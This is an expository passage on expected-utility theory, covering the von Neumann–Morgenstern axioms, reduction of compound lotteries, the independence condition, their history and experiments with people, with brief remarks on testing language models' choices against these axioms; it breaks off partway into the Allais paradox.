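# Independence and Solvability Conditions on Probability Mixtures, and Their Use in Testing Language Models

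## Lotteries, mixtures and the expected-utility theorem

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a consistent agent chooses when it is uncertain what its choice will bring. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Rather than assuming utilities, they started from an agent's ranking of gambles and worked out conditions on that ranking under which suitable utilities must exist. The most disputed of these conditions concern gambles built from other gambles. Researchers now also test whether the choices of large language models satisfy them.

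### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An *outcome* is anything the agent can end up with and has preferences about, such as $100. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to 1. "$100 with probability 0.3, $20 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so is $20 for certain, which gives a single outcome probability 1. As Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the term covers any risky option, not just gambles, for which the agent knows the probabilities or finds it suitable to act as if it did. Surgery that has succeeded in 99% of a million similar patients is therefore a lottery, but a bet on a football match is not, because nobody knows the chance that a midfielder gets sent off.

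A *mixture*, written pA + (1−p)B, is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Let A be $100 for certain and B a coin toss for $40 or nothing. Then 0.25A + 0.75B gives $100 with probability 0.25, $40 with probability 0.375 and nothing with probability 0.375. Despite the plus sign, a person receives only one of A and B, so, as von Neumann and Morgenstern point out, one prize cannot affect the enjoyment of the other.

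An agent *weakly prefers* A to B when it ranks A at least as high as B. Someone who likes money weakly prefers $20 to $10, and weakly prefers $20 to $20. *Strict preference* is weak preference in one direction only, as with $20 over $10. *Indifference* is weak preference in both directions, as a person might have between $45 for certain and a coin toss for $100. From here on, "prefers" alone means "strictly prefers".

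### Completeness and transitivity

*Completeness* is the condition that, of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Given a choice between $45 and a coin toss for $100, it may prefer either or be indifferent, but it must rank them in one of these ways. Raising the $45 to $46 can show whether a person is indifferent or has no ranking. Someone who is indifferent and likes money will take the $46 over the toss, while someone who cannot compare the two may still be unable to.

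Whether a rational agent must have complete preferences depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness is nearly automatic, since the agent has to do something. *Preferences and Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defends the condition on this ground. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view gaps seem quite possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness perhaps the most questionable condition, because it covers hypothetical lotteries that nobody will ever face. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that a theory that permits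 gaps might be more realistic, and noted that it would yield a utility with several dimensions instead of a single number. A common fallback, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to require only that an agent *could* fill the gaps without violating the other conditions.

*Transitivity* requires that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. If $50 ranks at least as high as a coin toss for $110, and the toss at least as high as a 30% chance of $150, then $50 must rank at least as high as the 30% chance. The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument. Suppose someone prefers the $50 to the toss, the toss to the 30% chance, and the 30% chance to the $50. Starting with the $50, he pays a dollar to swap it for the 30% chance, another dollar to swap that for the toss, and a third to get the $50 back. Each swap was an improvement by his own ranking,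 but together they left him with the same $50 and three dollars poorer.

Some philosophers reject transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument, associated with Larry Temkin, that the salient feature may be speed when comparing cars A and B, safety for B and C, and beauty for A and C, so the three preferences need not be transitive. John Broome replies that a fully described car does not become more or less desirable depending on which car it is compared with. Whether or not a cycle of strict preferences can be rational, no utility function can represent it, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

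### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and an agent that ranks all the lotteries over them. Treat a compound lottery, one with another lottery among its prizes, as the same thing as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. (This is an assumption in its own right, called *reduction*.) The modern form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then has four conditions:

1. Completeness.
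2. Transitivity.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some probability p makes it indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
4. Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

The ranking meets all four exactly when there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another just in case its expected utility is at least as high. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

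EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

It follows that the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts: EU(pA + (1−p)B) = p·EU(A) + (1−p)·EU(B).

The theorem requires the words "exactly when" in the fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Stefánsson both state independence in one direction only: if the agent weakly prefers B to A, it weakly prefers the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A. This is slightly too weak. An agent might rank any chance of $100, however small, level with $100 for certain, and rank only the certainty of getting nothing lower. This agent meets the one-way condition and the other three, but no utilities can represent its preferences. A 50% chance of $100 would need a utility halfway between those of nothing and $100, and the agent ranks it level with $100. The two-way condition excludes such an agent.

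The theorem lets us describe an agent's preferences over infinitely many lotteries with just one number per outcome. Suppose the only outcomes are $0, $50 and $100, and set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The value of u($50) then determines how the agent ranks every lottery over these outcomes. If u($50) = 0.7, for instance, the agent prefers $50 for certain to a 60% chance of $100, but prefers an 80% chance of $100 to the certain $50.

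The agent need not have calculated any expected utilities. Stefánsson stresses that the utilities describe the agent's ranking numerically and need not correspond to anything the agent recognises in itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likewise wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### Expected utility and expected money

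Ranking lotteries by expected utility is different from ranking them by expected money, even when all the prizes are money. Suppose an agent can choose between $1 million for certain and a coin toss for $2 million or nothing. Both options have an expected value of $1 million, so an agent that cared only about expected money would be indifferent. Most people prefer the certain million. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.8 for $1 million and 1 for $2 million fit this preference, because they give the toss an expected utility of 0.5, against 0.8 for the certain million. If the prize rises to $3 million, with a utility of 1.1, the toss has an expected value of $1.5 million but an expected utility of only 0.55, so an agent with these utilities still chooses the certain million.

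An agent of this kind is *risk averse* about money because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a risk-averse agent will pay up to $1,000 to insure against a 0.03% chance of losing $1 million, although the expected loss is only $300. An insurer can therefore charge $600 and both sides gain.

The four conditions put no limit on the shape of the utility function, so the opposite attitude to risk is equally consistent with them. The same textbook describes Chris, who has $29 and badly wants a $30 toy. Chris would stake $9 to win $1 on a coin toss, at an expected loss of $4, because one more dollar would buy the toy and losing $9 would mean giving up little else of interest. The theory does not, however, allow a further taste for or against risk in the utilities themselves. Two lotteries with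 the same expected utility rank equally, however widely one of them spreads its prizes, and Stefánsson reviews several critics who object to this.

### The choice of zero and unit

An agent that satisfies the theorem's conditions has many utility functions. If ranking lotteries by the expected value of u matches the agent's preferences, then so does ranking them by the expected value of a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function works. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set to 0 and Cardiff to 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5.

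Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with temperature. While people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, any numbers in the right order could represent temperature. The gas thermometer left only the zero and the unit to choose, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utility leaves the same two choices, so differences in utility can be compared (the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff), but "twice as good" has no meaning because moving the zero changes the ratio. Two agents' utilities also cannot be used to tell which of them would gain more. Two travellers may have identical rankings with Cardiff at the top, though one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

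*Ordinal* utilities record only the order of outcomes, so their averages can't show which of two gambles is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coin tosses, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now has the higher average.

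### Origins

When the 1944 book appeared, most economists regarded utility as ordinal. Earlier writers had treated it as a measurable quantity; Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738, had taken it to be the logarithm of a person's wealth. As Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*, economists rebuilt their subject on preferences in the 1930s and 1940s and seemed to have got rid of measurable utility for good, but von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it almost at once. The economists used indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally well and require only a ranking of bundles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that it was hard to accept these curves and still reject numerical utility. The curves exist only if the consumer can compare all bundles, and it takes very little more to suppose that he can also compare gambles over them, from which numerical utilities follow.

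The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a more ambitious result in 1926, deriving an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but he gave no full proof and had much less influence. The 1944 book treated the subject mainly in words, and its second edition, in 1947, added an appendix with the derivation from axioms. Those axioms include rules for combining mixtures and differ slightly from the four above. Independence is not stated among them. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) write in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that its absence "caused great confusion" until the economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952. The condition had first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash.

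### A warning about names

The terminology has never been standardized. Fishburn and Wakker distinguish independence for lotteries from two related conditions: the *sure-thing principle*, for choices where the probabilities are not given, and *conjoint independence*, for options with several attributes. All three are unrelated to the statistical independence of events.

The third condition of the theorem, which this report calls *solvability*, requires the middle option to match some mixture of the other two exactly. Many textbooks call this condition continuity, but von Neumann and Morgenstern used that word for a weaker condition that doesn't require an exact match, now usually called the *Archimedean condition*. Given the theorem's other conditions, either one is enough, which is probably why writers conflate them. They are still different conditions to test.

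| Name used here | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | The agent is indifferent between a compound lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities | Decomposability, "no fun in gambling" |
| Independence | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0 | Substitutability (often for the one-way version) |
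| Solvability | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some p makes it indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C | Continuity |
| Archimedean condition | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse | Continuity |

### Why ask a language model

The theory relies on a person's answers to many simple questions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and who must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that has an equal chance of holding tea or milk. The choice shows whether the preference for tea over coffee is stronger or weaker than the preference for coffee over milk. They thought it important that mere "questioning" should produce such rankings reproducibly.

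People quickly tire of choosing between lotteries, but a language model can answer thousands of such questions at little cost, and a researcher can repeat each one, reverse the order of the options or change the wording. Since the theorem needs only choices, the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the model wants anything. If the model's choices maximize the expected value of a single utility function, they must satisfy all four conditions, so a persistent violation of any one of them is evidence that the choices don't maximize any such function.

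## Reducing mixtures of mixtures to simple lotteries

Suppose a draw gives someone a 60% chance of a ticket and a 40% chance of $10. The ticket pays $30 with probability 75% and $10 otherwise. To get $30, the person must win the ticket and then win on it, which has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Otherwise the person gets $10, with probability 0.55. An agent that satisfies reduction is therefore indifferent between this two-stage lottery and a single draw with a 45% chance of $30 and a 55% chance of $10.

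In symbols, with ∼ for indifference, the condition is

q(pA + (1−p)B) + (1−q)B ∼ qpA + (1−qp)B

for all A and B and all probabilities p and q. In the example, A is $30, B is $10, p is 0.75 and q is 0.6. If the consolation prize is some third thing C instead of B, the right-hand side becomes qpA + q(1−p)B + (1−q)C. The recipe is the same for any number of prizes and stages: multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the paths that end in the same prize.

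### Identity, preference or behaviour

Many mathematical treatments leave an agent no way to violate reduction. If a lottery just is a list of outcomes with their final probabilities, the two-stage arrangement and the single draw are the same list, and nobody can prefer a thing to itself. The mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor took this approach in 1953 with *mixture sets*, which Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, compare with a looser alternative. A mixture set is a collection of objects in which any x and y and any number μ from 0 to 1 determine a further object, xμy, meaning "x with weight μ, otherwise y". Three rules govern it:

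- x1y = x
- xμy = y(1−μ)x
- (xμy)λy = x(λμ)y

The last rule is reduction with an equals sign where the condition above has indifference.

These rules don't guarantee the version with three different prizes. Suppose three equally long roads run from a junction to towns X, Y and Z, and the mixture of two places is the point a given share of the way along the route between them. All three rules hold. Mixing X and Y equally gives the junction, and then giving Z a weight of one third gives a point on Z's road. Mixing Y and Z equally also gives the junction, and then giving X a weight of one third gives a point on X's road. With lotteries, both procedures would give each town a one-third chance. Galaabaatar and colleagues list two extra rules that exclude such cases.

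In the looser alternative, a *generalized mixture set*, indifference replaces equality. The two-stage lottery and the single draw are now different objects, and the agent has to rank them level. The definition also needs a fourth rule, for a first stage that leads to better or worse odds on the same two prizes:

(xλy)μ(xβy) ∼ x(μλ + (1−μ)β)y.

When the rules are equalities, this rule follows from the other three. It doesn't follow when they are only indifferences, because an agent may be indifferent between two things and still care which of them is a prize in a larger lottery.

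Only experiments can show whether people are in fact indifferent between a compound lottery and its one-stage equivalent. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) quotes Paul Samuelson's remark that "only algebra, not human behavior" goes into defining that equivalent. If people paid more for one lottery than for the other, the algebra would still hold, but the result would show that people respond to something a list of final probabilities leaves out.

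Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version is their axiom 3:C:b:

α(βu + (1−β)v) + (1−α)v = γu + (1−γ)v, where γ = αβ.

The equation can mean either that the two gambles are identical or, since u and v stand for utilities, that the agent is indifferent between them. Galaabaatar and colleagues consider the second reading consistent with the book. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explicitly requires indifference in its axiom of decomposability, which is separate from its axiom about substituting one prize for another.

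Some independence conditions also involve reduction. Harrison and colleagues, following the economist Uzi Segal, distinguish two of them. *Compound independence* requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a compound lottery with A as a prize to the same lottery with B in A's place. *Mixture independence* applies the same requirement to the one-stage lotteries that result from multiplying out the probabilities in those compound lotteries. An agent that satisfies reduction and compound independence also satisfies mixture independence, so an agent that violates mixture independence must violate at least one of the other two, but the violation doesn't show which. An agent can satisfy mixture independence without satisfying reduction, because mixture independence only concerns lotteries whose probabilities have already been multiplied out.

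### The argument for reduction

The usual argument assumes that only a lottery's final outcomes and their probabilities matter to an agent. Splitting the draw into stages changes neither, so on this assumption the agent has no reason to prefer a staged draw to a single one, or the reverse.

The claim about splitting is mostly arithmetic. It assumes that the ticket's 75% is the chance of winning once the person holds the ticket, and that the person can do nothing useful between the draws. Someone who could sell the ticket before the second draw would have an option that the single draw doesn't offer. Given these assumptions, critics have to deny that only outcomes and probabilities matter, or point out that the agent may not have calculated the probabilities.

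### A taste for gambling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might like or dislike taking a chance in itself. Ramsey had already noted in 1926 that bets measure beliefs inexactly because some people enjoy the excitement of betting and others dislike it. Someone who enjoys suspense feels it twice with the ticket arrangement and only once with the single draw, so they might pay more for the ticket arrangement even though the odds are the same.

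Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought 3:C:b came closer than any of their other axioms to ruling out a utility of gambling, but they still found it plausible given the psychology available to economists at the time. On the last page of their book, in a passage that Harrison and colleagues quote, they suggested that a theory that allows such a utility would have to abandon or radically change 3:C:b, and they expected the mathematics to be hard.

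That suggestion assumes that the other axioms still hold. Suppose someone values money at face value but adds $5 to the value of any gamble, however many draws it takes. He satisfies reduction, because his valuation depends only on the final probabilities. He prefers a coin toss for $96 (worth 48 + 5 = 53 to him) to $50 for certain. Now suppose he has only a 50% chance of receiving whichever he picks, and otherwise gets nothing. The $50 becomes a 50% chance of $50, worth 25 + 5 = 30, and the toss becomes a 25% chance of $96, worth 24 + 5 = 29. He now prefers the $50, so he violates independence. A taste for gambling therefore violates reduction only if it depends on how the draws are arranged, as a taste for suspense does.

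### When the uncertainty resolves

A job applicant may have a 45% chance of an offer whether the employer decides in one step next month or draws up a shortlist this week and chooses from it next month. The shortlist would still matter to an applicant who has to decide whether to renew a lease. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory of choice for agents who care about when they learn things. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) describes such an agent as maximizing expected utility at each stage, with a utility function that can differ between stages.

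Suppose an agent values the second stage at its expected money, and the first stage at the expected square root of that value. The ticket has an expected value of $25, so the arrangement with the ticket scores 0.6 × √25 + 0.4 × √10 ≈ 4.26, which is worth as much to the agent as a sure $18.19. If the whole draw for the 45% chance takes place at the second stage, the agent values it at its expected $19. If it all takes place at the first stage, it scores 0.45 × √30 + 0.55 × √10 ≈ 4.20, equivalent to a sure $17.67. The final probabilities are the same in all three cases, but this agent would pay up to $1.33 to have the whole draw at the second stage instead of the first.

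This is a strong objection to reduction as a rule for lotteries that stretch over months. It is much weaker when the two draws happen within seconds of each other and nobody can act in between. Halevy notes that when an agent knows the probabilities at both stages, there is no behavioural reason to expect its attitude to risk to differ between them.

### Valuing one stage at a time

Segal gave up reduction without appealing to time. The agent in his 1990 theory doesn't mind whether a whole draw takes place at the first stage or the second. When both stages involve chance, the agent first replaces each second-stage lottery with the sum of money it ranks level with that lottery. It then evaluates the one-stage lottery that remains. An ordinary expected-utility agent would reach the same answer this way as by multiplying. Segal's agent may not, because it can use *rank-dependent utility*, a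 theory that Quiggin proposed in 1982, in which the agent transforms probabilities before weighing the prizes. For an agent who values money at face value, a lottery with probability p of the higher of two prizes is then worth

lower prize + (higher prize − lower prize) × f(p).

Let f(p) = p², so that the agent gives a 50% chance the weight of a 25% chance. The ticket is worth 10 + 20 × 0.75² = $21.25. The whole arrangement is worth 10 + 11.25 × 0.6² = $14.05, and the single draw is also worth 10 + 20 × 0.45² = $14.05, so the agent seems to satisfy reduction. If the prizes are swapped, the ticket pays $10 with probability 75% and $30 otherwise, and anyone without a ticket gets $30. The ticket is then worth 10 + 20 × 0.25² = $11.25, and the whole arrangement is worth 11.25 + 18.75 × 0.4² = $14.25. But the equivalent single draw, with a 55% chance of $30, is worth 10 + 20 × 0.55² = $16.05,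 which violates reduction. An experiment that always gave the smaller prize to anyone without a ticket would never detect this violation.

Segal's agent is harder to defend than the job applicant, who could explain why early news is useful. The agent values the same chances of the same prizes differently merely because they are grouped differently. The theory makes sense as a description of people who take problems one step at a time. Whether it also describes a reasonable way to choose depends on whether grouping can matter for its own sake.

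### The effort of calculating

Even an agent that cares only about outcomes and probabilities has to know the final probabilities. Someone who hears "60%" and then "75%" may feel that the chance of $30 is better than even.

Economists have begun to include the effort of evaluating options in their models. In *Complexity Aversion*, Gu and Chan (2024) describe an agent who ranks options by expected utility minus a penalty for complexity. In their example, one investment pays 1, 3 or 4 with equal chances, and another pays 2 for certain. The risky investment has the higher expected payoff, but an agent with a large enough complexity penalty chooses the certain 2. Complexity in their model depends on how finely an option's payoffs divide the possible states of the world, not on the number of stages. A similar penalty for each extra stage would make an agent value the ticket arrangement below the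 single draw.

Some evidence suggests that effort matters in practice. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) asked people to value riskless payments that were split into pieces to resemble lotteries. Their valuations showed the same anomalies as valuations of real lotteries, including apparent distortions of probability, even though the tasks contained no probabilities. Subjects who showed these anomalies also tended to show them with real lotteries. The experiment was not about compound lotteries, but it suggests that some departures from expected utility come from the difficulty of evaluating an option and have little to do with attitudes to risk.

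A person who violates reduction because the arithmetic is hard will presumably change his mind when someone shows him that both options give a 45% chance of $30. Such violations are a poor reason to drop reduction as a standard for agents who know the final probabilities, but they do make it a less accurate description of people and a less reasonable demand on anyone who has to choose quickly.

### Redescribing the outcomes

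Defenders of reduction can answer the objections about gambling and timing by describing the outcomes more fully. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* says that if an agent had a taste for gambling, that taste would be part of the outcomes. "$30 after two exciting draws" is then a different outcome from "$30 after one", just as "$30, known in January" differs from "$30, known in June". The two arrangements no longer have the same outcomes, so reduction doesn't require indifference between them.

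This answer can protect reduction from any evidence. If someone pays more for one arrangement than the other, a defender can always say that the outcomes must have differed in some way that mattered to that person. The answer also fits badly with the rest of the theory, because the theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes. Those lotteries would now include an impossible one, a single draw whose prize is "$30 after two exciting draws".

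A researcher can keep the condition testable by deciding in advance which differences count, or by measuring the extra ingredient separately. Royden, Suppes and Walsh did the latter in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*. They designed an experiment to measure how much a person values gambling itself and to predict the person's later choices from the result. A utility of gambling measured this way can turn out to be wrong, unlike one that a defender introduces only after seeing the choices.

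### Experiments with people

The best-known test is Halevy's. He offered each subject a bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns, and every urn held ten balls, each of them red or black:

- The *half-and-half* urn held five balls of each colour.
- The *unknown* urn held a mix that nobody described to the subjects.
- For the *eleven-ticket* urn, a random draw from tickets numbered 0 to 10 fixed the number of red balls.
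- The *all-or-nothing* urn held ten red balls or ten black ones, with equal probability.

Every bet except the one on the unknown urn gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, so a subject who satisfies reduction values those three bets equally. Subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and sold it if a random offer was higher. A winning bet paid 2 Canadian dollars in the main experiment, which had 104 subjects, and 20 dollars in a second experiment with 38.

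Only 23 of the 142 subjects gave the three equivalent bets the same price. A one-cent error would be enough to make the prices unequal, but random errors would raise prices as often as they lowered them, and Halevy found a consistent difference. With the 20-dollar prize, the average price was $8.37 for the half-and-half urn, $7.25 for the eleven-ticket urn and $7.74 for the all-or-nothing urn. He varied the order of the urns in that experiment, and the order didn't explain the gap. Of the 23 subjects whose prices were equal, 17 named exactly half the prize for every urn. They may have calculated the expected value or just liked the round number.

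The other subjects departed from reduction in different ways. About 35% of the whole sample ranked the urns by how much the number of red balls could vary. Another 35% or so fitted Segal's theory, setting similar prices for the half-and-half and all-or-nothing urns and a different price for the eleven-ticket urn. These shares are partly a matter of judgement, because 47 subjects gave rankings that matched neither pattern exactly, and Halevy assigned them to whichever seemed closer.

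He also offers an explanation for why some subjects disliked variation. Suppose a person bets on red for two draws from the same urn, replacing the ball in between. The half-and-half urn gives a 25% chance of winning twice and a 25% chance of winning nothing. With the all-or-nothing urn, both chances are 50%, so a cautious person has good reason to avoid it. Halevy suggests that people may learn to avoid such variation from situations with repeated risks, and then also avoid it for a single draw, where both urns give the same 50% chance of winning.

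He designed the experiment to study *ambiguity*, people's attitude to unknown probabilities, and found that it was closely associated with reduction. Of the 23 subjects who satisfied reduction, 22 priced the unknown urn the same as the half-and-half urn, while only 6 of the other 119 did. The link was weaker in a later paper, *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*. Most subjects who were neutral about ambiguity failed to reduce compound risks, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral. Subjects also disliked compound risks more as the overall chance of winning rose.

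How often people violate reduction seems to depend heavily on the task. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) used the same kind of design with policy makers as well as students, and most of them reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were known and simple enough. This gives some support to the view that violations are largely due to difficulty with the calculation.

How researchers pay their subjects may also matter. Many experiments ask for dozens of choices and then pay for one picked at random, which makes the whole session a compound lottery. Harrison and colleagues therefore had some subjects make a single choice and paid them for it, while others made 40 choices and were paid for one. Their compound lotteries used "double or nothing". In one of them, a subject had equal chances of $10 and $20, and a result of $10 led to a coin toss for $20 or nothing. This lottery reduces to a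 75% chance of $20.

The subjects who made a single choice showed no violation of reduction, but the test had little chance of detecting one. Only 32 of them chose between a compound lottery and its one-stage equivalent, and they were spread over as many as ten pairs. The 62 subjects who each made 40 choices did violate reduction. The share who picked the compound lottery differed from pair to pair (p < 0.0001), so it can't have been 50% in all of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subjects had no way to express indifference, and indifferent people need not choose at random; they might all pick the option that is easier to read.

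A second comparison avoids that difficulty. Harrison and colleagues checked whether subjects who chose between a compound lottery and some third lottery made the same choice when the one-stage equivalent replaced the compound lottery. In 4 of 15 such comparisons, significantly more subjects switched in one direction than in the other. They tended to choose the compound lottery over the third lottery, but the third lottery over the one-stage equivalent. These subjects apparently preferred compound lotteries to their equivalents, the reverse of the average preference in Halevy's experiment. The published article, *Reduction of compound lotteries with objective probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2015), again reports violations when the experimenters pay for one choice in 40.

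Failures of reduction can also look like failures of independence. In the Allais paradox, many people make a pair of choices that departs from expected utility, and most writers attribute this to violations of independence. *Deconstructing the Allais Paradox* (Shechter, 2020) reports that violations of reduction were the larger problem, both when subjects chose between lotteries and when they priced them.

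## The independence condition on common components

Independence requires an agent to rank two lotteries that share a component as if the shared component were not there. People easily confuse it with reduction because both conditions involve lotteries built from other lotteries, but reduction concerns two forms of the same lottery.

Suppose someone prefers $45 for certain to a coin toss for $100. Now suppose that an earlier draw gives this person only a 50% chance of the chosen option, and otherwise $10. With the probabilities multiplied out, the choice is between these two lotteries:

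- $45 with probability 0.5 and $10 with probability 0.5
- $100 with probability 0.25, nothing with probability 0.25 and $10 with probability 0.5

Independence requires the person to prefer the lottery with the $45, and to still prefer it if we replace the $10 with a car or a parking fine, or raise the probability of the $10 to 99%.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, offer two ways to read the condition. In the first, two gambles depend on the flip of a biased coin, and if they give the same thing on heads, an agent should compare them by what they give on tails. The second treats independence as a cancellation law, like removing the same term from both sides of an inequality. *Money pumping*, an essay on an online forum, gives an equivalent version with four lotteries. If pA + (1−p)C is better than pB + (1−p)D, then A must be better than B or C better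 than D. If neither were, the agent could swap A for B and then C for D without losing anything at either step, so the first mixture could not be better than the second.

### A third option on the menu

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is a different condition with a similar name. It requires that adding an option to a menu not reverse a choice between the options already on it. A diner violates it by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry on hearing that the kitchen also has cherry. The diner could have chosen the cherry pie, whereas in the independence condition for lotteries, C is something that chance may deliver whichever option the agent chooses.

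An agent can satisfy independence without satisfying the menu condition, and vice versa. An agent that ranks lotteries by their worst possible prize satisfies the menu condition, because it always picks the option highest in one fixed ranking. But it violates independence, because it prefers $20 for certain to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, yet becomes indifferent when both options carry an extra 50% chance of nothing. Another agent might pick the lottery with the higher expected money from any pair, but the second-best from any longer menu. Its pairwise choices satisfy independence, but its choices from longer menus are inconsistent with them. Some benchmarks for language models call the menu condition "independence", and a score on that condition doesn't show whether a model satisfies independence over lotteries.

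### From staged lotteries to one-stage lotteries

Reduction helps to produce independence when the agent also satisfies compound independence, which lets it replace a prize in a staged lottery with a better prize and always improve the whole. The person who prefers $45 to a coin toss for $100 shows how:

1. By compound independence, the person prefers "an even chance of $45 or $10" to "an even chance of *the coin toss* or $10", where the toss takes place at a second stage.
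2. By reduction, the person is indifferent between the lottery with the second-stage toss and a single draw that gives $100 with probability 0.25, nothing with probability 0.25 and $10 with probability 0.5.
3. By transitivity, the person prefers the even chance of $45 or $10 to that single draw, as independence requires.

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, points out that reduction and compound independence, together with continuity, yield expected-utility theory, but that either condition alone is compatible with every possible ranking of one-stage lotteries. An agent with any such ranking can satisfy compound independence by valuing staged lotteries one stage at a time.

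Volij (1993), in *Rationality Without the Reduction Axiom*, describes the independence axiom as combining compound independence and reduction. Segal thought the evidence at the time counted against reduction and that people seemed to satisfy compound independence.

### How the condition stayed hidden

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is correct even though their axioms do not include independence, because the way they mix utilities already assumes it. Their axioms combine "utilities", each of which corresponds to a whole class of options among which the agent is indifferent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $45 and a coin toss for $100, so that both have utility u. The mixture "half u, half v" is well defined only if it has the same value whether u stands for the $45 or for the toss. This requires that swapping the $45 for the toss inside a mixture never changes how the mixture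 ranks, which is independence for options between which the agent is indifferent.

The book compares this step with adding masses. If two objects have the same mass, either can replace the other on a scale without changing the total. Fishburn and Wakker reply that physicists established this fact about masses by experiment, whereas experiments on choice have cast considerable doubt on its counterpart for gambles. They regard the mathematics of 1944 as sound but think it was unfortunate to start from classes of equally good lotteries, because people choose between the lotteries themselves.

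Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, explained the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed. Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. By then there were several versions of independence. Herman Rubin had used an "if and only if" version in a 1949 working paper, and Marschak and Nash had stated independence for indifference in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. The versions for indifference, weak preference and strict preference are equivalent under a continuity condition somewhat stronger than solvability. Herstein and Milnor needed the indifference version only for fifty-fifty mixtures.

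Neither Marschak nor Nash claimed the idea as new. Wakker, Moscati and their co-authors argue that Nash reached it on his own and deserves credit, alongside Marschak, for the first correct axioms for expected utility under risk. They support this with letters collected in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence*. In one from 1992, Paul Samuelson calls Nash a loner and says he knows of no influences on him. A recollection after 42 years is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Nash's paper, which gives no source for the idea.

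Samuelson hesitated to accept independence until 1950. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had claimed in 1948 that a weaker condition was enough for expected utility, namely that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. Samuelson convinced Savage by letter that they needed the full independence condition. Savage convinced Samuelson that the condition was reasonable, at first with an argument about bets that guarantee a loss. Samuelson then found an argument he liked better, that the parts of a mixture are "mutually exclusive", a phrase von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used.

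A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one. But a person who wins A will not also have C, so Samuelson saw no reason for C to affect how much A is worth. His argument rules out effects that depend on having both prizes, but the *chance* of C might still affect how a person feels about A, or about missing it.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais pressed this point at a conference in Paris in May 1952, which Samuelson and Savage also attended. His best-known problem asks for two choices. The first is between

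- *the certain million*: $1 million for certain, and
- *the near-certain gamble*: $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01.

The second is between

- *the 11% chance*: $1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing, and
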